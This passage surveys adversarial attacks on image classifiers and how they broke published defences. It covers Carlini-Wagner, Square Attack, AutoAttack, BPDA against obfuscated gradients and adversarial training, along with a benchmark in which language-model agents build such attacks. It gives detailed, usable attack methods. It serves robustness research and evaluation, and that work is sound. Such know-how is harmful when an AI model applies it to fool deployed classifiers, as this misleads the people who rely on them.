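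The search over pairs requires much more computation for larger images. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 36 billion pairs of values, and the attack must rank them at every step. Carlini and Wagner could not run it on ImageNet, and when they removed the search over pairs, its success rate fell sharply.

### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

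Carlini and Wagner started from the same penalty idea as the L-BFGS attack. For a target label t, they

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

In this version c weights the misclassification instead of the size of the change. The function f must be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs t. They compared seven such functions, and the one they chose uses the logits, Z:

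f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

The inner difference is the amount by which the target's score trails the best other score. Once the target leads by κ, f stops falling and the optimiser can reduce the objective only by shrinking δ. The resulting image is barely misclassified when κ = 0, and the network misclassifies it with more confidence as κ increases.

The choice of f strongly affected the results. For random target digits, the average L2 change on MNIST was 3.47 with this function and 4.35 with cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks had used. Three functions based on the network's output probabilities did worse, and reached the hardest target for only 17% to 24% of images. Carlini and Wagner explain that probabilities hardly change near the original image and then change abruptly. For one of the weaker functions, the average slope was about one millionth at the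 original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, and the size of the change stops affecting the search. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so one value of c works throughout.

Pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because the clipped point is not where the optimiser expected to be. Carlini and Wagner instead replaced each pixel with a function of a new variable wᵢ:

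xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of wᵢ gives a valid pixel. For example, wᵢ = 0 gives a pixel of 0.5 and wᵢ = 2 gives about 0.98. The optimiser can therefore search over w without limits.

A binary search finds roughly the smallest c for which the attack succeeds, trying a smaller c after each success and a larger one after each failure. The comparison of the seven functions used 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 optimiser steps per value.

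Gradient descent works poorly on the other two norms, L0 and L∞, so their attacks need extra steps. The L0 attack starts by running the L2 attack with changes allowed to every pixel. It then restores the pixel whose change contributed least to the misclassification, freezes it, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last set of pixels that worked. With a random target on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 to 56 for two variants of the saliency-map attack.

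The L∞ norm is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, gradient descent reduces the first and lets the second grow, then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, the sum of max(δᵢ − τ, 0). They started with τ = 1 and multiplied it by 0.9 after each round in which all the changes stayed below it. In both the L0 and L∞ attacks, they started with a very small c and doubled it until the attack succeeded.

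These attacks never failed on the undefended MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, even after the researchers rounded each pixel to one of its 256 storable values. When rounding spoiled an example, a search that adjusted one pixel at a time always repaired it. The L∞ attack, however, had only a small advantage over an iterated gradient sign attack. With random targets on MNIST, its average change was 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the gradient sign attack. With the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the gradient sign attack did better, at 0.0078 compared with 0.0092. The gradient sign attack was also about ten times faster.

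A better loss would not help the search on the two-input network, because the margin itself is flat to the left of (0, 0). Carlini and Wagner's attack also relies on random starting points to escape such flat regions.

### A search that uses only scores

All these attacks fail if the gradient carries no information. Gradient masking can cause this by making a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoids gradients. It needs only the scores that the network outputs, so it also works in the black-box setting.

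The L∞ version of Square Attack begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, shifting each colour channel in a stripe by +ε or −ε at random. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, chooses +ε or −ε for each colour channel in the square, and runs the network. It keeps the change if the margin has fallen and discards it otherwise. The search ends when it finds an adversarial example or reaches the query limit.

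The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If each square covers 10% of a 32 by 32 image at first, it is 10 pixels wide. The attack halves this area eight times over 10,000 queries, and by the end it changes single pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks process an image in small square patches. They used only the values +ε and −ε because successful L∞ changes usually push nearly every pixel to its limit. The L2 version cannot change one region independently of the rest, so it moves some of the allowed change from one square window to another.

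On the two-input network, a version of the attack that flips one coordinate at a time would try only the four corners of the square, so the flat region that stops PGD would not affect it. At ε = 1.3, the margin is −0.1 at the two right-hand corners and 2.5 at the two left-hand corners. From a left-hand corner, flipping x2 leaves the margin unchanged, so the attack discards the flip, but flipping x1 gives an adversarial example.

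On ImageNet networks, Square Attack, which uses random search, needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous score-based L∞ attack. Its convergence proof is weaker evidence that random search works on large images, because the proof covers a variant of the method on smooth functions, and one of its assumptions does not directly hold for the attack's square-shaped changes.

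### AutoAttack

By 2020 most papers proposing a defence tested it with PGD, but each research group chose its own step size, number of steps and loss. High robust accuracy could therefore come from a robust network or a badly tuned attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every model and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

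Two of the four attacks are forms of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget, and each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, the first checkpoints come after steps 22, 41 and 57. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point it has found. Croce and Hein used cross-entropy loss to compare APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, and APGD beat the best of the six on 32.

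The first form of APGD uses cross-entropy, which can fail when a network's scores are scaled up. The cat picture has scores of 5.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "ship". Multiplying the network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answer for any image, but it lowers the probability of "dog" here to around e⁻¹³⁰, which a 32-bit floating-point number stores as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy then also becomes zero, and PGD stops moving.

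The second form uses the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores and reverses the sign. For the cat picture the ratio is −1.3/4.9, or about −0.27, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss and runs it against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

The third attack is FAB, which *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Like DeepFool, it treats the decision boundary as locally linear and looks for the smallest change that crosses it. The fourth is Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries. The three gradient-based attacks together take about 1,900 steps per image.

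Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for 8 of those. Some papers had used only part of the test set, so the smallest differences may be due to sampling, but this can hardly explain drops of 30 points. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one. The model's developers had run PGD from 180 starting points with 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image.

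The following table gives the robust accuracy of five of these networks under each attack. Two networks come from Mądry and colleagues, and the others from defence papers by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). The L∞ budget is 0.3 for MNIST and either 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logits ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
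|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

No single attack was best against every network. Pang's network looked highly robust against the attack using the cross-entropy loss, but the attack using the logits-ratio loss fooled it on every image. FAB did not fool Xiao's network on any image the network had classified correctly, while Square Attack cut its accuracy to 20.44%. The four attacks together lowered accuracy further than Square Attack alone, because other attacks succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed.

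The conjecture about PGD holds fairly well for Mądry's two networks, since later attacks lowered the published figures by only 1 to 3 points. Pang's results show that it fails on some other networks when PGD uses a fixed loss.

Anyone can check the successful attacks behind the 0.00% by running the network on the altered images. The 89.48% means only that 100 steps with one particular loss found no adversarial examples for those images. A fifth attack or a longer run could also lower the combined figures for the four attacks, such as the 88.50% for Mądry's MNIST network.

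AutoAttack's fixed settings make its figures comparable, though not exact. If two networks score 53% and 49% under the same four attacks, the difference cannot be due to one research group tuning its attack less carefully, though the attacks may still suit one network better than the other. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It was still in use in 2026, when *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* ran it on 1,024 validation images per model and cited its fixed settings and variety of attacks as reasons for its popularity.

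Classifiers with a random component are harder to judge because an altered image may fool the network on one run and not on the next. Attacks on them are therefore measured by the error rate over repeated runs. In three of their nine tests of such classifiers, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them. The random component had little influence on the models in the other six tests, so they attacked these without averaging gradients. Average robust accuracy over five runs was lower than reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven of them and by 37.7 points in the worst case.

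## Defences re-tested with stronger attacks

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it with attacks that other people designed for undefended networks. Those attacks may fail only because they do not suit the defence. To check, other researchers write an attack that accounts for how the defence works (an adaptive attack) and measure accuracy again under the same norm and budget. Because only the attack has changed, a large fall in accuracy shows that the original test overstated the defence's robustness. If accuracy does not fall, the defence may be robust, or the new attack may also be weak.

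### Defensive distillation

A group led by Nicolas Papernot proposed defensive distillation in 2015. It changes how a network turns its scores Z into probabilities, by adding a temperature T:

pᵢ = e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T).

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The cat picture, with scores of 5.1, 3.8 and 0.2, gets probabilities of 78%, 21% and 0.6% at T = 1, but 34.0%, 33.6% and 32.4% at T = 100.

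The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network is in use.

To give confident answers at T = 100, the second network has to learn scores about 100 times larger. For the cat picture, it would need scores of 510, 380 and 20 to reach a probability of 78%. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1, scores this large usually make the gradient of the cross-entropy round to zero, as in the earlier example where the cat picture's scores were multiplied by 100. Such scaling doesn't change which class scores highest, so the zero gradient is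 not evidence that adversarial examples are further away.

Attacks that relied on this gradient stopped working. In the original tests on MNIST, attack success fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the scores directly, produced the chosen wrong label on every image tested, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in all three norms. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and the average L2 size of the change was −0.05.

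Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no robustness. That fits their MNIST results, where the average L∞ perturbation for a random target rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. On CIFAR-10, however, the average perturbation rose by about 80%, from 0.013 to 0.023 in L∞ and from 0.33 to 0.60 in L2, although it remained small.

The older attacks failed against distillation for different reasons. L-BFGS worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it a loss based on the scores. A version of the saliency-map attack that already used scores failed because it gives equal weight to changes in every class's score, even for classes that are very unlikely to be predicted, and distillation magnifies those changes. The fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the scores by the temperature T, and they could not explain why.

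They also broke distillation without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an undefended network and required the wrong class to lead by a set amount, κ. Nearly all examples made with κ = 20 fooled a second undefended network, but fooling the distilled network equally reliably required κ = 40.

### Detectors

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. They broke all ten in both the white-box and black-box settings, and many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

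Each detector relies on a property that is supposed to separate adversarial images from natural ones. An attacker who knows the property can include it in the loss and search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector does not flag. The re-tests are therefore evidence against the idea that adversarial examples share a fixed property that always sets them apart.

One later detector used local intrinsic dimensionality, a statistic based on the distances from an input to its neighbours. Its developers had tried and failed to evade it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) evaded it without an adaptive attack, using adversarial examples that the original classifier misclassified with high confidence.

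### Nine defences from one conference

That detector was one of nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that Athalye and colleagues re-tested. They included every accepted paper that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, so they could not pick only easy targets. Seven of the defences relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design made the gradients useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

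Rounding can obfuscate a gradient. Suppose the two-input network first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. A small change to x1 then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD does not move. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients shattered. Their remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence to compute the output but replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth one when computing the gradient. Rounding hardly changes an input, so BPDA can treat the slope of the rounding step as 1. From (0.2, 0.1) with ε = 1.3, the attack follows the same path as PGD on the undefended network and reaches the adversarial example (1.3, 0.1).

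Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. BPDA replaces each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp when calculating the gradient, but keeps the jumps when calculating the network's output. Using the ramp for both gives the exact gradient of a different network, and Athalye and colleagues found that this worked far worse.

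Other defences change the image or the network at random on every run, so a gradient from one run may not help on the next. Attackers can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. One such defence switches off neurons at random, and its developers had tested it with only a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Another defence resizes and pads the image at random. Its developers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and it succeeded on every image, even though they counted a success only if the network was wrong in ten out of ten runs.

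Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs many steps. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, the final gradient is about 10³⁰ times smaller. Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through those steps. If the defence is a loop g, the attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z and computes gradients through h instead of g.

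The following table gives the five cases for which Athalye and colleagues quote an accuracy from the original evaluation. The re-tests used the original norms and budgets.

| Defence | Images | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
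| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The 30% in the second row is lower than the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The developers had trained the network on examples from a weak attack, and the network did not withstand a stronger one. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed robustness of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, both of which use adversarial training.

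### Purification

PixelDefend is a purifier, which tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. It uses a generative model, trained to estimate how probable an image is, to search for the most probable image close to the input. Its developers thought that nobody could attack the whole system because gradients would vanish as they passed through the generative model. BPDA avoids computing those gradients by treating the purifier's slope as 1.

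Defense-GAN works similarly but replaces the input with the closest image that a generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues used reparameterisation to find adversarial examples among the generator's own images. These would pass through unchanged and fool the classifier if the search for the closest image were perfect, but the search is imperfect and often altered them enough to spoil the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of MNIST images, so the break of Defense-GAN is the only partial one.

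Later purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds random noise to the input to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise over many steps. An attack therefore has to deal with both the randomness and the long computation. Lee and Kim re-tested diffusion purifiers in 2023 using PGD with gradients averaged over repeated runs, and measured much lower robust accuracy than in the original evaluations.

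### Checking for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
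- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

An attacker with full access to a model can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one must be missing adversarial examples. In its developers' own tests, thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another network.

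The test without a limit works because a large enough budget makes robustness impossible. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must then give every image the same answer, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes is only 10%. An attack that leaves accuracy at 40% with that budget has therefore failed.

On the two-input network with ε = 1.3, PGD started at (0, 0) finds no adversarial examples, although they make up about 2% of the square. A few hundred random samples would almost certainly include one and show that PGD had missed it. This check is much weaker on images, because random noise rarely fools even undefended networks. Finding 100,000 harmless samples in a 3,072-dimensional space is therefore little evidence of whether gradients are masked.

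A defence can pass all five checks and still mask gradients, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the checks compare one attack with another, and both may fail for the same reason. Failing a check also doesn't show how to repair the attack. AutoAttack has a similar limitation because its fixed settings cannot adapt to a new kind of defence.

Developers can miss weaknesses in their own defences even when they test them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen recent defences, most of which the developers had already tried to attack adaptively. The idea of an adaptive attack was well known by then, but carrying one out well was still difficult. Tramèr and his co-authors advised attackers to study a defence's code, because a paper often describes it imperfectly.

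### Language models as attackers

Each of these re-tests took expert work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that work language models could do alone. They narrowed about 612,000 research papers down to 211 diverse defences with public code, but could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort. The final set contains 51 implementations from 46 papers, along with 24 simplified defences from a Google course on evaluating robustness.

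An agent (a language model that can write and run code) receives a defence and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the perturbation budget. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The agent works in four stages: it runs the defence, makes it differentiable, takes one gradient step, and extends that step to an iterated attack.

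In March 2025, the best agent on real code used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. It broke 13 of the 24 simplified ones. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified defences, or 75%, but only 13% of the real ones. (The count behind that 13% is uncertain, since the main text gives 6 of 51 and a figure caption gives 9.)

Most failures happened before the attack itself began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable. It built a working single-step attack for 13 of them and an iterated attack for 11. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, largely because the models kept calling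 functions missing from that version.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of one 2021 purifier from 86.5% to 6.4%. Another purifier from the same year uses a score-based generative model, a close relative of diffusion models. Its accuracy was 85.3% without an attack and 85.5% or higher after the agents' attacks. Because these attacks failed to lower its accuracy, they provide almost no evidence about its robustness.

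A score of 100% may also be unattainable. The set includes several adversarially trained networks, such as TRADES, which had 85.4% accuracy without an attack and 57.2% under the best agent's attack. It would count as broken only if its accuracy fell below 42.7%, and perhaps no attack within the budget can achieve that. Carlini and colleagues also caution that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so a success on the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken.

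Results improved within months. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the simplified ones. Their strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%, respectively. No results for newer models appear to have been published by October 2026, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

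### Judging an untested defence

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that had failed under later analysis by 2025. This count doesn't give a failure rate, because researchers often choose to test defences they expect to break. The ICLR 2018 re-test is better evidence of the rate because it covered every eligible paper. Seven of the nine defences failed, but nine papers from one year are a small sample.

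A new defence's high robust accuracy deserves little trust until people other than its developers have attacked it. The attack tools that developers use may be too weak. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues (2025) compared more than 100 attack implementations and found that only a few outperformed the rest. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly blame a lack of rigour in evaluations for slow progress on small perturbations.

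Many of the broken defences hid the gradient, so their failures are much weaker evidence against defences that leave gradients usable and have withstood several independent adaptive attacks. Adversarial training is the main example of such a defence, though its measured robust accuracy is still only an upper bound on the true value.

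## Adversarial training: gains and costs

Adversarial training attacks a network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. The idea is nearly as old as the discovery of adversarial examples, but the form now in use comes from Mądry and colleagues, who stated it as a single optimisation problem in 2017.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small:

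minimise over θ: the average of loss(θ, x, y).

This puts no limit on the loss a short distance away from a training image. Mądry and colleagues therefore replaced the loss at each image with the largest loss anywhere within the budget:

minimise over θ: the average of max { loss(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is below 0.69 exactly when the margin is positive, so an inner maximum below 0.69 would mean that the network is robust at that image. However, PGD may miss the highest loss, so a low value during training does not prove robustness.

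The outer step needs the gradient of that maximum with respect to the weights. Changing the weights alters the loss at every point within the budget and may also move the worst point. By Danskin's theorem, if a single perturbation δ* is the worst, the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of the loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. The movement of the worst point can be ignored because, after a very small change in the weights, the attacker gains almost nothing by moving from δ* to the new worst point.

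Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. The ReLU is not differentiable at zero, which Mądry and colleagues dismiss because training almost never lands exactly there. PGD may also stop at a local maximum, and the weight update is then only sure to help against perturbations near the one it found. Mądry and colleagues also state that the update lowers the worst-case loss whichever worst perturbation the attack has found, but their proof shows only that the opposite update would raise it. When several perturbations are equally bad, both updates could raise it, as Latorre and colleagues pointed out in 2023. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on experiments, in which the loss on freshly generated adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

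### One training step

The two-input network illustrates a training update. Its margin is b − w1h1 − w2h2, with b = 2.5 and both weights equal to 1. Suppose training adjusts these three numbers and keeps the first layer fixed. At ε = 1.3, the earlier PGD run ended at (1.3, 0.1), where the hidden neurons output 1.4 and 1.2 and the margin is −0.1. At that point, the loss falls at a rate of 0.525 per unit of margin. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore raises b to 2.552 and lowers w1 to 0.927 and w2 to 0.937.

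The smallest margin in the square is now 0.12, at the corner (1.3, −1.3), so one update has made the network robust at this input. An ordinary update at (0, 0) would have changed only b, because both hidden neurons output zero there, and the smallest margin would still be −0.09.

This input also had a tie, since every point on the right-hand edge of the square had a margin of −0.1. If the attack had ended at the corner (1.3, 1.3), where h2 is zero, the update would have left w2 unchanged. The smallest margin would then have risen only to −0.05, at the opposite corner.

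For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues moved each image in a batch to a random point within the budget of 8/255 and ran seven PGD steps of 2/255 with the weights frozen. They then made one ordinary weight update on the altered images. They used a single random start per image because each image gets a new start in every epoch. The repeated attacks make training slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the compute for an iteration with the now common ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one.

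### What the first networks achieved

The strength of the attack used in training turned out to be decisive. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and tested each version at 8/255:

| Training | No attack | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On fast gradient sign examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

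The network in the second row classified the altered images better than the unaltered ones. It had learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that a single step produces, but had no resistance to any others.

Network size also affected accuracy. A narrower network trained on PGD examples reached 79.4% accuracy without an attack and 43.7% under PGD. The smallest MNIST networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but gave the same answer for every image when trained on PGD examples.

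The larger MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack, apparently by filtering out small changes in pixel brightness. Its weights show that only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each compared a pixel's brightness with a threshold. A dark pixel that stays below the threshold after the largest allowed change has no effect on the rest of the network. This works for digits, where pixels are mostly black or white, but not for colour photographs. Mądry and colleagues also built these features in by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

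AutoAttack later lowered the accuracy first reported for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by only one to three percentage points. Even so, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under this attack was 44.04%, so it misclassified more than half of the test images.

### Splitting the error

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed a widely used variant, TRADES, in 2019. It starts from an identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

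Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but would misclassify after some perturbation within the budget. Figures from the RobustBench leaderboard show both errors for three CIFAR-10 networks. The boundary errors are lower bounds because they were measured with AutoAttack, which can miss adversarial examples.

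| Network | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.9% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| TRADES | 15.1% | 31.8% | 46.9% |

TRADES gives each part of the error its own term in the loss:

loss(f(x), y) + β · max { D(f(x), f(x′)) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The right-hand term penalises any change in the prediction caused by a perturbation within the budget, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A larger β gives more weight to stability and less to accuracy. Because the right-hand term doesn't use the label, it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

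It is unclear how much of the gain came from the new loss. In 2020, Leslie Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images during long runs of adversarial training but peaks and then falls on test images. Wizwand's *Image Classification on CIFAR-100 (test) (Robust and Natural Accuracy)*, a page that collects published results, lists a typical case from 2021. Robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from a peak of 26.8% to 19.38% by the end of training. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly over the same period, from 52.29% to 53.27%, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the decline.

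The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to keep the weights from the point in training when the network was most robust on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that this early stopping matched the gains of nearly all the newer training methods, including TRADES. Their network has 53.42% robust accuracy on the leaderboard and the TRADES network has 53.08%, but Rice and colleagues' network is also twice as wide.

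### More data and larger networks

A network that overfits should benefit from more images, and in adversarial training the benefit has been large. The leaderboard has several CIFAR-10 entries with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design:

| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
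| With extra real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With 1 million generated images | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| With 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The top two rows come from the same paper, so the gain of almost nine points between them is fairly good evidence for the effect of data. The training recipes differ in the other rows. The generated images come from models that imitate the CIFAR-10 training set, so the improvement required no new photographs.

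*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used the same 100 million images to train three architectures. Robust accuracy rose with network size, from 58.50% for an 18-layer network to 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16.

Bartoldson and colleagues turned such comparisons into a formula. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using seven settings of image quality, and fitted

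loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. B and E depend on image quality. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms but leaves E, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited network.

The fit implied that the best earlier network, in the last row of the table, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.59% robust accuracy. A much larger run, on 300 million distinct generated images, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

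### A ceiling near 90%

The same formula, extrapolated far beyond the experiments, levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. Both the 90% limit and the 10³⁰ estimate depend heavily on the chosen formula. They also apply only to one family of architectures and one way of training, so a better algorithm could change them.

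They also tested whether people could exceed the ceiling. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions of these images, and the three people then labelled the originals. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the altered versions. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

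Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if two of the four labellers were right, or if one was right and confident, which left 727 images invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. The rest showed nothing recognisable. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

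The close match between the 90% ceiling and the 90.46% for people may be a coincidence. Three labellers from the research team are a very small sample, and the attack was aimed at the network, so the test doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. The invalid images are more important, because the 8/255 budget assumes that no allowed change alters the true label, and this assumption failed for about 7% of the test set. It probably fails more often for robust networks than for ordinary ones, since an attack that fools a robust network has to change features that people also use.

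### The state of the leaderboard

The network with 73.71% robust accuracy still led the CIFAR-10 L∞ table in spring 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead lists the network from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) as the most robust, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, but its lead disappears under an adaptive attack.

MeanSparse adds an operator to a network after adversarial training. The operator replaces any internal value close to its training-set average with that average. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, and that blocking them gives an attacker less to exploit. But the operator's output is constant within that range, so its gradient there is zero. They give this as their reason for adding it only after training. An attacker faces the same obstacle, but can get round it with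 BPDA's substitute gradient.

| Original network | Original robust accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

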